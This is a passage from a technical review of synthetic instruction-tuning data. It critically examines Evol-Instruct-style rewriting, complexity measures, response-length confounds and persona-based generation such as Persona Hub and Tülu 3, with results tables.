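The agreement term did improve the problems, though. When the generator trained with it, 95.4% of its problems were usable, meaning they had the right format and the solver could reach a valid answer. The share was 84.9% when the generator trained without the term, and 71.5% before reinforcement learning.

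The model used an average of more than 26,000 reasoning tokens on each finished problem, compared with about 17,500 to 21,700 on problems from the AIME competition and about 1,200 on those from GSM8K. The same model's reasoning also determined the reward, so the figures show that the training met its target. They are weaker evidence that the problems are harder for other models or for people.

Zhan and colleagues also compared their problems with existing datasets, using 50,000 problems from each and Qwen3-30B-A3B as the teacher throughout. The table shows each student's average score on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and OlympiadBench, a larger set of competition problems.

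| Training problems | Qwen3-8B, short solutions | Qwen3-8B, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6 | 65.4 |
| OpenMathInstruct-2 | 29.4 | 65.8 |
| PromptCOT | 33.3 | 67.9 |
| NuminaMath | 32.4 | 68.2 |
| MathSmith | 36.6 | 71.8 |

This is a better test than WizardLM's comparison with Vicuna because the teacher and the number of problems are the same. But the reasoning for MathSmith's problems was more than twice as long as for NuminaMath's, so the student trained on MathSmith's long reasoning probably saw far more text. The differences are also small in absolute terms. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, and three more correct answers account for almost all of MathSmith's 3.6-point lead over NuminaMath in the right-hand column.

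The advantage also depended on the teacher and the student. With Qwen2.5-32B as the teacher and 40,000 problems from each source, MathSmith and NuminaMath tied on both AIME 2024 and OlympiadBench. Students with 1.7 or 4 billion parameters did slightly worse on OlympiadBench when trained on MathSmith's problems than on OpenMathInstruct-2's, perhaps because MathSmith's were too hard for them to learn from.

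### Rewriting in 2026

Researchers still make instructions more complex in rounds, but they now specify more precisely what may change. *Evolutionary Task Discovery* (2026) describes WizardLM and its successors as heuristic rewriting and argues that these methods lack a unified way to control both which skills a task combines and how complex it is.

*Steerable Instruction Following Coding Data Synthesis with Actor-Parametric Schema Co-Evolution* (2026) describes a stricter procedure for programming instructions. Each rewrite may add at most one new constraint on the program's structure, and software must be able to check that constraint without running the program. Any program that satisfies the new instruction must also satisfy the old one, and a given set of example programs must all fail the new instruction. These rules ensure that each rewrite makes the instruction harder to satisfy,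 but on their own they would also accept an instruction that no program could satisfy.

In *SEIF*, Ren, He and colleagues (2026) train the rewriting model as well as the student. Both start as copies of the same model. The rewriter adds constraints to an instruction, the student answers, and a frozen copy of the student judges what share of the constraints the answer meets. The rewriter's reward is the share that the student fails, or zero if another frozen copy judges the instruction contradictory or invalid. The student then trains on the new instructions by reinforcement learning, with the share of constraints it meets as its reward, and the cycle repeats.

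Over three cycles, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's IFEval score rose from 73.9 to 78.6. Without rewriter training, the score reached only 75.9, so more than half of the gain came from adapting the instructions to the student. The method controls difficulty as well as complexity, because the student's failures determine the rewriter's reward.

Instruction evolution is also used for agents. In an example from *CoEvolve* (2026), an agent using a music app must log in, fetch the current queue and the user's liked songs, work out which queued songs are not yet liked, and like each of them. Most of the original tasks had few steps and a simple end state.

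*Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that, over successive rounds, generated tasks went from involving one object and one skill to several of each, and agents took more steps to complete them. More steps do not necessarily mean harder decisions, since an agent can repeat one simple action many times.

*EvoMCP* (2026) applies the idea to agents that use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to software. It uses verified tasks as seeds for the next round and changes them based on the student model's attempts. On three benchmarks, this worked better than training once on a fixed set of verified examples. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) uses a similar process to write tests for agents, making a task more complex only after rules and a verifying agent have confirmed that it is valid.

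### How rewriting fails

Each added requirement can conflict with an earlier one. If a fourth round told the model to answer the dinner request in ten words, no response could also include the schedule. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar conflict in a rewritten instruction that asked for a very short response with four sections.

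The risk that constraints conflict grows quickly because the number of pairs rises faster than the number of constraints. Three constraints form three pairs, and six form 15. If each pair had an independent 2% chance of conflicting, about 6% of instructions with three constraints would contain a conflict, compared with 26% of those with six.

None of WizardLM's four rules tests whether a rewritten instruction contains contradictory constraints. The refusal rule removes such an instruction only if the teacher model replies with a short apology. The teacher may instead ignore one of the constraints, and the student model then learns to do the same.

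Later methods check for conflicts directly. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* tests whether constraints from its templates are compatible before combining them. *ImpRIF* (2026) has a model pick the largest set of constraints that do not contradict one another, up to a chosen number. Such a model can still make mistakes. In the method of Ren and colleagues, the rewriter would earn a reward for every contradiction that the filter missed, because the student is certain to fail part of a contradictory instruction.

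Other rewrites make no sense, or ask for something nobody would want. *WizardLM* includes two in its illustration of the method, which starts from "1 + 1 = ?". One asks how to prove that 1 + 1 = 2 "in the Goldbach Conjecture", although the conjecture concerns even numbers greater than 2. The other gives Python code that picks a random number and asks for the value of an expression containing it, so there is no single answer. The code also would not run, because Python does not use ^ for powers. Both requests add information and avoid the forbidden phrases, so they would pass all four rules if the response were confident.

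Some later prompts ask the rewriting model to review its own work. *WizardMath* (2023), which applies Evol-Instruct to mathematics, and a prompt in *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers* (2024) both have it look for unreasonable elements. *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models* (2024) looks for signs of a failed rewrite in the response to the new instruction. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* has a model check each instruction for seven typical faults. A check for contradictions alone would let through a request that is consistent but pointless. Training on such requests may still be useful, since IFEval tests arbitrary rules such as a ban on commas. But higher scores on such tests do not necessarily make a model more useful to people.

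The third kind of failure is a sensible instruction with a wrong response. WizardLM's procedure makes this more likely because ChatGPT answers requests that it wrote to be harder for itself. The better the rewriting works, the more errors the responses should contain. The four rules remove only empty responses and short apologies, and some of those apologies can be good responses. For example, a correct reply to "Write a short apology to a customer" would probably be removed for containing "sorry" in fewer than 80 words.

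Later filters catch wrong responses better on some tasks than on others. MathSmith's agreement term penalises problems where the solver's answers vary, but not those where it makes the same mistake every time. Tests can often check the results of programs and agent tasks. For the dinner request, a program could count the dishes and add up the prices, but a person or another model would have to judge whether the lasagne would be cooked by seven.

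## Whether complexity itself improves the trained model

WizardLM's lead over Alpaca does not establish that complexity helps, because rewriting instructions to make them more complex can also make them more varied, change their topics and lengthen the responses. Testing whether complexity itself helps requires a way to measure it and experiments that vary it alone.

### Three ways to measure complexity

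In *#InsTag*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT tag each instruction with its intentions. "List 3 breakfast foods that are healthy" received three tags: food recommendation, quantity and health. ChatGPT made up its own tags, so the researchers dropped rare ones and merged near-synonyms, which reduced over 100,000 tags to about 6,600. They measured a dataset's complexity by the average number of tags per instruction, and its diversity by the share of all tags that it covers.

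*Tree-Instruct* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) measures added complexity in nodes of a semantic tree, a diagram of how the ideas in a sentence depend on one another. In response to a single prompt, GPT-4 turns the instruction into a tree, adds a set number of nouns or verbs as new nodes, and turns the larger tree back into an instruction. No separate program checks how many nodes GPT-4 added.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, trained a model to score complexity. They rewrote each of 2,000 Alpaca instructions five times with Evol-Instruct's in-depth prompts. ChatGPT then ranked and scored all six versions together. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA learned to predict these scores, which the researchers call Evol Complexity.

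The table shows how the measures differ on four versions of one request from their paper. ChatGPT assigned both sets of scores, while the tag and word counts are rough and were done by hand.

| Version | Tags | Nouns and verbs | Score when rated alone | Score when ranked together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Create a birthday wish for someone who loves animals." | 3 | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Asks for a heartfelt message that mentions a specific kind of animal | 4 | 18 | 8 | 2 |
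| Makes the same request in grander words, such as "felicitations" | 4 | 21 | 7 | 4 |
| Also suggests personal memories or details about the animal | 5 | 31 | 8 | 6 |

The third version adds no requirements to the second, so the tag count stays the same, but the ranked score doubles. A model trained on such scores may learn to treat pompous wording as complexity. The second version has more than three times as many words as the first, partly because it lists four kinds of animal as examples. ChatGPT gave even the simplest version 8 out of 10 when it rated each one alone, so Liu and colleagues had it compare versions instead.

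### Adding complexity to the same instructions

Zhao and colleagues took 1,000 Alpaca instructions and made three more sets by adding 3, 6 or 10 nodes to each instruction. GPT-4 wrote the responses in every set. The researchers trained a separate copy of LLaMA 2 on each set and compared each copy's responses with text-davinci-003's on AlpacaEval.

| Training data | Examples | Tokens | Win rate (%) |
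|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 1,000 | 186,464 | 46.02 |
| 3 nodes added | 1,000 | 385,760 | 59.53 |
| 6 nodes added | 1,000 | 546,731 | 66.38 |
| 10 nodes added | 1,000 | 608,556 | 72.66 |
| WizardLM's deepening prompt | 1,000 | 556,981 | 64.20 |
| More original instructions | 4,000 | 757,042 | 55.85 |

The last row tests whether complex instructions help only because they add text. The 4,000 simple examples contained 24% more tokens than the 1,000 most complex ones, although the paper describes this as a comparison at the same token budget. The model trained on the complex set still scored 16.8 points higher, so the size of the dataset does not explain the difference.

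Two other differences might explain the complex set's advantage. Its examples averaged 607 tokens, counting instruction and response, compared with 189 for the simple ones. The complex set therefore probably taught the student to write longer responses, which model judges tend to favour. The researchers also trained both models for the same number of steps. If each step used the same number of examples, as their settings suggest, the student trained on the complex set processed about three times as much text as the other.

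A further experiment makes length a less likely explanation, although the gain was small. The researchers added three nodes to instructions in 1,147 of the 6,206 conversations in the OpenChat dataset. LLaMA 2's win rate rose from 84.56% to 86.19%, a gain of about 13 of the 805 prompts, while its average response became slightly shorter.

Zhao and colleagues also wanted to separate complexity from changes of topic, so they had GPT-4 rate how closely each rewrite kept to its original, from 0 to 1. Tree-Instruct averaged 0.69 and WizardLM's deepening prompt averaged 0.56. The Tree-Instruct set with six added nodes had about as many tokens as the WizardLM set and scored 2.2 points higher, so staying closer to the original topics at least did no harm.

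An easy-to-hard curriculum, which trained on the 3-node, 6-node and 10-node sets in that order for a third of the steps each, gave a win rate of 70.95%. The reverse order gave 65.05%, and mixing the sets gave 62.59%. Training only on the 10-node set did best, at 72.66%. The easy-to-hard order may have beaten the reverse because it ended with the most complex data, but that would not explain why mixing did worst.

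### Holding diversity fixed

Lu and colleagues varied complexity by choosing among existing examples. From a pool of about 306,000, they drew ten sets of 6,000 that all covered every tag but differed in their average number of tags per example, from 6.7 to 16.6. LLaMA-13B's score on MT-Bench generally rose with that average, though the trend was unclear between sets with similar averages. They then held the average at five tags and varied the share of tags covered. The score also rose with coverage, but appeared to plateau between 50% and 90%.

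This design separates the two properties better than most, because each experiment fixes one and varies the other. But the researchers counted tags over whole conversations, so the sets with the most tags probably contained more turns and more response text. Training on longer conversations could by itself have raised the score on MT-Bench's two-turn questions.

Liu and colleagues compared measures of complexity by using each to choose 6,000 training examples for LLaMA-13B. They drew on two pools. The rich one had about 300,000 examples from WizardLM, ShareGPT and UltraChat, a set of synthetic conversations. The weak one had 100,000 from Alpaca, FLAN and two human-written datasets. The table gives the MT-Bench scores. It also includes the score for choosing the longest responses, which they tested as a measure of quality.

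| Examples chosen | Rich pool | Weak pool |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Longest instructions | 5.89 | 4.00 |
| Responses the base model finds least predictable | 4.06 | 1.89 |
| Most tags | 6.18 | 4.98 |
| Highest Evol Complexity | 6.27 | 5.57 |
| Longest responses | 5.94 | 5.65 |
| Most nodes, from a sample of 50,000 | 5.65 | 4.82 |
| Highest Evol Complexity, from a sample of 50,000 | 5.73 | 5.29 |

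Evol Complexity did best of the complexity measures and was the only one that clearly beat random choice in both pools. In the weak pool, however, choosing the longest responses worked slightly better, even though that method ignores the instructions. Evol Complexity also sums the scores of all turns in a conversation, so it favours long conversations, as InsTag's count does.

Evol Complexity's advantage also depended on the size of the pool. When the researchers chose from only 50,000 examples of the rich pool, it did slightly worse than random choice. The unpredictable responses did very badly, apparently because most of them were very short.

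### A rewriting prompt that revises itself

*Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models* introduced Auto Evol-Instruct, which replaces WizardLM's hand-written operations with a prompt that a model improves. The starting prompt tells the rewriting model to list ways to make the instruction more complex, plan which to use, rewrite the instruction and review the result. The method then repeats four steps on a sample of about 2,000 instructions:

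1. The rewriting model takes a small batch of instructions through several rounds.
2. A second model, the optimiser, reads all the versions and lists what went wrong, for example that an instruction became no more complex.
3. The optimiser changes the rewriting prompt to fix these problems, for example by adding a rule that complexity must increase. It makes several attempts, each producing a candidate prompt.
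4. Each candidate rewrites a separate set of instructions, and the one with the lowest failure rate becomes the new prompt.

The failure rate is

$$
\lambda = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{r\in R}F(r)
$$

where $D$ is the separate set of instructions, $R$ contains the responses to their rewritten versions, and $F(r)$ is 1 if a response suggests a failed rewrite and 0 otherwise. One sign of failure is a response that begins with "Sure" and ends with a question mark, because the instruction probably left out something necessary. Revision stops when the failure rate no longer falls or after a set number of steps. Neither the complexity of the instructions nor the student's score enters the formula, so the method selects prompts that fail less often, not prompts known to teach more. In a test on school arithmetic, the student's score rose at first but dropped quickly after 12 steps, perhaps because the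 prompt had accumulated superfluous rules.

The paper used InsTag's method to tag 100 instructions from each dataset. Here complexity is the average number of tags per instruction, and diversity appears to be the number of different tags divided by the number of instructions.

| Data | Diversity | Complexity | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Alpaca | 1.95 | 4.06 | 57.9 (HumanEval) |
| After Evol-Instruct | 2.37 | 4.55 | 61.0 |
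| After Auto Evol-Instruct | 3.05 | 5.18 | 64.0 |
| GSM8K | 1.39 | 4.82 | 56.9 (GSM8K) |
| After Evol-Instruct | 1.69 | 4.90 | 61.4 |
| After Auto Evol-Instruct | 2.20 | 5.54 | 64.4 |
| Alpaca | 2.16 | 2.70 | 5.95 (MT-Bench) |
| After Evol-Instruct | 3.15 | 3.63 | 6.31 |
| After Auto Evol-Instruct | 3.19 | 3.89 | 6.71 |

The paper's text credits ordinary Evol-Instruct with the HumanEval score of 64.0, but its table assigns that score to Auto Evol-Instruct. Both properties and the score rise at each step, so the results cannot show which property was responsible. Two simple formulas for the HumanEval score illustrate the problem, one using only complexity $C$ and the other only diversity $D$:

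$$
57.9 + 5.45\,(C-4.06)\qquad\text{or}\qquad 57.9 + 5.55\,(D-1.95)
$$

Both give 64.0 for Auto Evol-Instruct. For Evol-Instruct they give 60.6 and 60.2, close to the actual 61.0. A formula that combined the two properties would fit as well.

The measures of complexity and diversity are also linked, because adding a new kind of requirement to an instruction raises both. The results differ on which one matters when only one of them changes much. On GSM8K, Evol-Instruct raised the score by 4.5 points with almost no change in complexity, whereas on Alpaca the step to Auto Evol-Instruct raised the MT-Bench score with almost no change in diversity. Neither result is strong evidence, because each dataset had only 100 tagged instructions. The new instructions also needed new responses, which may have affected the scores.

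The quality of those responses may matter more than the prompt. On GSM8K, the revised prompt raised the score from 61.4 to 64.4 with GPT-3.5 as the rewriting model, and switching to GPT-4 raised it to 70.7. If GPT-4 also answered the instructions it rewrote, better answers may explain some of the second gain.

### Response length as a rival explanation

Long responses could explain much of the apparent benefit of complexity. Model judges tend to rate them higher, and they give the student more tokens to learn from in each example.

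Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, tested response length directly. They picked the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses, regardless of the instructions, and tuned Llama-2-7B on them. GPT-4 preferred this model to one tuned on all 52,000 examples. The long-response model also won 46.3% of comparisons and lost 28.3% against a model tuned on LIMA's 1,000 hand-picked examples. Human raters, told to ignore length, preferred the long-response model to the full-Alpaca model in 71.0% of 425 comparisons.

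A judge's preference for long responses does not fully explain this. In one test, the researchers kept the full-Alpaca model from ending a response before 150 tokens, so the two models' responses were similar in length. GPT-4 still preferred the model trained on long responses. Forcing a model to keep writing may make its responses worse, so a second test, with Mistral-7B, is fairer. The researchers instead asked the full-Alpaca model for a certain number of paragraphs. The model trained on long responses won again, although its responses averaged 184 tokens and the full-Alpaca model's averaged 197.

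Long training responses are not enough to make a model better either. LIMA's responses were about twice as long as the selected Alpaca responses, but the model trained on LIMA lost to the one trained on the Alpaca selection.

The same study also chose the 1,000 longest responses from an Evol-Instruct dataset. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the model trained on these examples had a win rate of 4.09% against GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 3.16% for the model trained on Alpaca's. The two models' responses were about equally long. But Alpaca's training responses came from text-davinci-003, and Evol-Instruct's came from ChatGPT. When GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote the responses in both sets, the order reversed, with 6.00% for Alpaca and 5.12% for Evol-Instruct. The researchers suspect that GPT-3.5 Turbo handled the very long evolved responses badly. Even so, the reversal suggests that the first result came more from the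 responses than from the complexity of the instructions.

### When instructions become too complex

*Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers* (2024) varied the model that rewrote the instructions and kept the model that answered them fixed. Llama-3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters rewrote the same instructions from Alpaca, GSM8K and Code Alpaca, using the same operations in the same order. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct answered all of them. Six student models averaged 36.6 on strict IFEval when trained on the smaller rewriter's data and 34.2 when trained on the larger one's. Their HumanEval averages were 43.0 with the smaller rewriter and 40.0 with the larger. Some students did slightly better with the larger rewriter on particular tests, but a similar experiment with two Qwen2 rewriters also favoured the smaller model overall.

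The researchers suggest that the larger model followed the rewriting prompt more predictably and so produced less variety. It did assign higher probabilities to its preferred next tokens. The smaller model's instructions were also harder, according to ratings by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on a scale that apparently runs to 100. The researchers ran three rounds of rewriting and trained Llama-3-8B on each:

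| Rewriter and round | Alpaca difficulty | IFEval | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, round 1 | 66.35 | 35.49 | 63.38 | 11.44 | 48.17 | 37.60 |
| 8B, round 2 | 77.62 | 36.78 | 64.82 | 11.48 | 48.78 | 39.40 |
| 8B, round 3 | 82.44 | 33.09 | 65.88 | 14.12 | 44.51 | 40.80 |
| 70B, round 1 | 52.89 | 33.83 | 63.00 | 7.62 | 43.90 | 36.20 |
| 70B, round 2 | 68.16 | 32.53 | 64.59 | 10.04 | 42.07 | 36.60 |
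| 70B, round 3 | 75.73 | 35.12 | 64.75 | 11.82 | 43.29 | 37.20 |

In the smaller rewriter's third round, scores fell on IFEval and HumanEval but kept rising on both mathematics tests and on MBPP. By then, the rating model classed nearly 70% of the rewritten Alpaca instructions as "very hard". The researchers attribute the declines to instructions that were too complex and hard to understand. This would explain the lower IFEval score, but of the two programming tests, only HumanEval declined, so the same level of complexity was not too high for every test.

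Difficulty does not explain all of the smaller rewriter's advantage either. Its first-round Alpaca instructions were rated about as difficult as the larger model's second-round ones, yet the student trained on them scored three points higher on IFEval. Greater variety or fewer faulty instructions could account for the gap.

The right amount of complexity also depended on the student model. In a separate test, Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters scored slightly worse on IFEval when trained on the smaller rewriter's harder instructions, while larger ones scored better.

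The researchers then tried to improve the third round's result by keeping only a quarter of its Alpaca examples. Their rule favoured instructions that were easy for the model to predict but did little to help it predict the response. The IFEval score rose from 33.09 to 34.01, still below the second round's 36.78. Keeping only the shorter instructions instead lowered the score to 29.94, so long instructions were not the main problem.

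### Tests on reasoning data in 2025 and 2026

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Long Is More Important Than Difficult for Training Reasoning Models*, built two training sets with the same number of examples and similar reasoning lengths, one of hard mathematics problems and the other of problems with several easy parts. Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 7 and 32 billion parameters learned about equally well from either set. On AIME 2024, the smaller model scored 13.3% after training on the easy multi-part problems and 10% after training on the hard ones, a difference of one problem in 30.

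A second experiment used problems made by joining two unrelated questions. In one example, the first question is how quickly 48 blacksmiths can shoe 60 horses at five minutes per shoe, and the second is how many of 25,197,624 hot dogs are left over after packing them in fours. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 33.3% on AIME 2024 whether it was trained on these pairs or on single hard problems.

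Next, Shen and colleagues kept difficulty constant and varied the length of the reasoning. They trained the larger model on sets of 300 problems with reasoning of about 1,500, 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000 tokens. Accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 87.6% to nearly 93%, and accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, rose from 56.9% to over 63%. But the set with the longest reasoning also had eight times as many tokens as the shortest, so the improvement may come from the total amount of text as well as the length of each solution.

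Longer output does not always mean better reasoning. In *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning on a dataset of long solutions produced longer responses than the other methods compared, but much lower accuracy. The model had copied the rambling style of its training data.

*Complexity-aware fine-tuning* (2025) trained two small models separately on easy, medium and hard questions. The three groups gave similar results when a model judge sorted the questions by the reasoning they required. When the researchers instead sorted them by the small model's uncertainty about the answer, one small model learned better at first from the easy and medium questions, and the other showed no significant difference.

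These results are stronger evidence against the value of difficulty than against the value of complexity. Shen and colleagues' easy problems combined several easy parts, so they had more requirements than a problem with one easy part and would receive more tags and contain more nodes. They were complex in that sense, and they worked as well as the hard ones. Testing complexity itself would require comparing instructions that have few and many requirements but equally long responses, which was not done in any of these experiments.

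## Personas as a source of diversity

Most instructions in a dataset can ask for much the same thing even if they are demanding. To vary them, developers put a different persona into each generation prompt, because they expect a nurse and a musician to need different things from a language model.

### Why one prompt keeps giving similar items

A generator that samples randomly can respond differently to the same prompt each time, but every output comes from the same probability distribution, and a few ideas usually have most of the probability. Suppose ten ideas for an exam question share 90% of the probability equally, and 1,000 rarer ideas share the other 10% equally. In 200 attempts, the generator would produce all ten common ideas and about 20 of the rare ones. In 10,000 attempts, it would produce about 630 of the rare ideas, but roughly 9,000 of the questions would use the ten common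 ones.

*Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) describes a similar pattern. A model is asked 200 times for five exam questions, each time in a new conversation. The first 30 batches cover varied topics, but by batch 50 the same question structures return with superficial changes. The model cannot avoid repeating its earlier questions because they are not in its context.

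Models are capable of more variety than they usually show. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examined 1.1 million poems by 16 models. The models overused a small set of stock words, opening phrases and rhymes, but all had a "long tail" of rarer abilities.

Part of the cause is how developers train models. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises earlier research in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety, but later training on preferences between responses reduced it. After that later stage, for 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test about common falsehoods, a model's answers all had the same meaning. This is less of a concern for TruthfulQA, where many questions have only one correct answer, than a similar narrowing would be when models are asked to write new instructions.

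Using personas changes the distribution instead of drawing from the same one more often. If $t$ is the type of task and $c_i$ is the $i$-th of $N$ personas, the two methods sample from

$$
\text{One prompt: } p_G(x\mid t)\qquad\qquad \text{Personas: } \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_G(x\mid c_i,t)
$$

The second expression is an average of $N$ distributions, each with its own most likely outputs. A problem about reaction rates may be rare under the general prompt but the most likely output when the prompt specifies a chemist. If the generator ignores the persona, the two expressions are equal and the personas add no diversity.

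### Building a billion personas

Persona Hub is the best-known collection of personas. Ge and colleagues built it in three stages:

1. **Inferring personas from text.** They gave a model passages from RedPajama v2, a large collection of web text, and asked who was likely to read, write, like or dislike each one. A guideline on giving injections to children led to a pediatric nurse. A more detailed passage usually gives a more detailed persona.
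2. **Expanding through relationships.** Some people, such as young children, rarely appear as the likely readers or writers of web pages. The researchers therefore had the model name people in a close relationship with each persona, and repeated this for six rounds. The nurse led to a chronically ill child, a colleague and a medical supplier.
3. **Removing near-duplicates.** One filter compared the words in the descriptions and another compared their embeddings. Both used a similarity threshold of 0.9.

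The number of rounds comes from the idea that six steps of acquaintance connect any two people. After a further filter removed low-quality descriptions, 1,015,863,523 personas remained.

The word filter used MinHash, a fast way to estimate the overlap between two sets, which here is the number of words in both descriptions divided by the number in either. If two descriptions each have 20 distinct words and share 19, the overlap is 19 / 21, just over the limit of 0.9, and the filter removes one of them. If they share 18, the overlap is 18 / 22, or about 0.82, and both pass. The embedding filter can catch some of the remaining paraphrases, but its limit of 0.9 is also lenient. Ge and colleagues suggest a stricter limit, such as 0.5, when a developer needs only about a million examples and wants them to be very different from one another. The billion personas are therefore distinct descriptions,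 but many may lead to similar instructions.

To use a persona, a developer adds it to a request such as "Create a math problem". The prompt can also include examples, each paired with a persona that a model inferred from that example. To produce instructions for a chatbot, Ge and colleagues had the generator guess what the persona might ask. In one version, they added examples from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and consider the resulting instructions closer to real users' requests.

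### New settings or new problems

To test how much personas affect the output, Ge and colleagues generated mathematics problems from pairs of personas whose embeddings had a similarity of 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. They took the most probable token at each step to eliminate random variation. More similar personas tended to produce more similar problems, but the problems were less similar than the personas. Even when the personas had a similarity of 0.9, most pairs of problems scored between 0.6 and 0.75. The problems became more alike when the prompt also required them to involve finance and probability, presumably because a narrower task leaves less for the persona to change.

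Ge and colleagues concluded that personas can keep data diverse even across a billion examples. Their embedding test gives only limited support for this, because an embedding reflects a problem's setting as well as its mathematics. For example, one of their personas, a linguist, led to a problem about 100 conversations. "How are you?" appears in 60 of them, "Thank you" in 45 and both in 20, and the task is to find how many contain at least one of the phrases (60 + 45 − 20 = 85). A restaurant owner persona could lead to the same calculation about customers who order soup or salad. The two problems would have different embeddings, but a student model would be trained on the same method twice.

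Personas with mathematical expertise can also change the method a problem requires. The persona of a group theory professor led to a proof about subgroups, which a general request for a math problem would be less likely to produce. Ge and colleagues note that such personas tend to yield harder problems, so an experiment that adds personas may be testing the effects of both difficulty and diversity.

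### The mathematics experiment

In their main training experiment, Ge and colleagues used GPT-4 as the generator. It wrote one problem for each of 1.09 million personas, without being shown any examples. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, was the teacher and wrote the solutions. They set aside 20,000 problems for testing and tuned the student, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-7B, on the other 1.07 million.

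The student scored 64.9% on MATH. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the version tuned by the model's own developer, scored 49.6%, although possibly under a different scoring method. Two preview versions of GPT-4 Turbo scored 64.3% and 64.5%, and GPT-4o scored 76.6%. The student's score was strong for such a small model in 2024. No MATH problems were used to generate the training data, so the benchmark was held out.

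The experiment had no control without personas, so the gain could come from the stronger teacher or from the sheer number of worked solutions.

Two further results make it unlikely that the problems were worthless or nearly all the same. Two mathematics experts checked 200 of the harder problems and found only seven invalid. The student model's score also kept improving as the researchers added more problems, which would be unlikely if the later ones only repeated the earlier ones. But the improvement is only indirect evidence of variety, since a model can also learn from a second solution to a familiar problem.

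### Tülu 3 and the choice of skill

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) used about 250,000 personas from Persona Hub to generate data for three skills. The resulting examples made up about 30% of the model's supervised fine-tuning data.

| Skill | Examples written with personas | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Following checkable constraints | 29,980 | GPT-4o |
| Mathematics | 219,940 | GPT-4o |
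| Python programming | 34,999 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |

The checkable constraints belonged to the same 25 types as IFEval's. The researchers wrote one or two example instructions for each type, 33 in total. GPT-4o then wrote each new instruction from a persona and one of these examples. For mathematics and programming, it received a persona but no example.

To test the value of this data, the researchers retrained the 8-billion-parameter model without it. They also trained a version without the mathematics data, which apparently also included material from other sources.

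| Benchmark | All data | Without persona data | Without mathematics data |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 72.8 | 53.6 | 70.6 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 76.8 | 64.1 |
| MATH | 31.5 | 30.1 | 23.5 |
| HumanEval | 86.2 | 84.5 | 86.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 13.5 | 12.0 |

When Lambert and colleagues removed the persona data, the GSM8K score rose slightly, according to their table, although their text says that scores fell on all the skills the data targeted. The MATH score fell only a little, even though nearly 220,000 mathematics examples had been removed. The remaining training data included about 114,000 mathematics problems from two existing collections, which were apparently enough to replace most of the benefit of the persona problems.

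Only IFEval shows a large effect, a fall of 19.2 points. But removing the persona data also removed nearly 30,000 examples of the types of constraint that IFEval tests. The researchers checked for copied test prompts, so the model trained with persona data probably had not seen the test items, but it had been trained on every type of constraint in them. That training could explain its whole advantage, since the experiment had no equivalent data written without personas.

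In preference training, the next stage, a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. Lambert and colleagues tested three persona-based sets of such pairs, for constraints, mathematics and programming. Only the constraint set improved the model's score on the skill it targeted, and the other two slightly lowered the overall average. Personas alone cannot explain the constraint set's improvement, since all three sets used them.

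For the same stage, the researchers made constraint data without personas by adding IFEval's constraint types to randomly chosen existing instructions. A set of about 26,000 pairs, in which the better responses had passed an automatic check, raised the IFEval score by only one point, while the persona set of about 20,000 pairs raised it much more.

The two sets also used different methods to make their pairs of better and worse answers, so the apparent benefit of personas may have another cause. In the persona set, GPT-4o rewrote each instruction to relax one constraint, and the response to the easier version served as the worse answer. Each pair therefore trained the model on one particular constraint. In the other set, several models answered the instruction and GPT-4o rated their responses, so the better and worse answers might differ in many ways.

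### Measuring diversity of wording and of content

Whether personas increase diversity depends on what one measures. Diversity of wording is variation in the words and phrases of a dataset. One way to measure it is n-gram diversity, where an n-gram is a series of $n$ consecutive words:

$$
\text{n-gram diversity}=\frac{\text{number of different n-grams}}{\text{total number of n-grams}}
$$

"Plan a dinner for four" and "Plan a dinner for six" each contain four two-word sequences. Three of these appear in both prompts, so five of the eight sequences are distinct and the score is 0.63. Researchers often add up the ratios for several sequence lengths $n$, so published scores can exceed 1.

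Diversity of content is variation in what the texts are about or what they require. Chen, Waheed and colleagues (2024), in *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data*, measured it by having a language model sort texts into groups. The model first reads samples from the dataset and lists the attributes that best separate them. It then sorts ten random texts by these attributes and checks whether each group makes sense. The researchers repeat the sorting $N=5{,}000$ times and calculate

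$$
D=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{C_i}{S_i}
$$

where $C_i$ is the number of groups in round $i$ and $S_i$ is the number of texts per group. If the model sorts ten texts into two groups of five, the round scores 2 / 5 = 0.4. Five groups of two would score 5 / 2 = 2.5.

The two measures can give different results. The problems about greetings and soup would share few phrases, so their n-gram diversity would be high, but a model that sorted them by mathematical method would put them in the same group. The group score can also reflect writing style as well as content, because the model chooses which attributes to sort by.

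### Persona-written prompts and human ones

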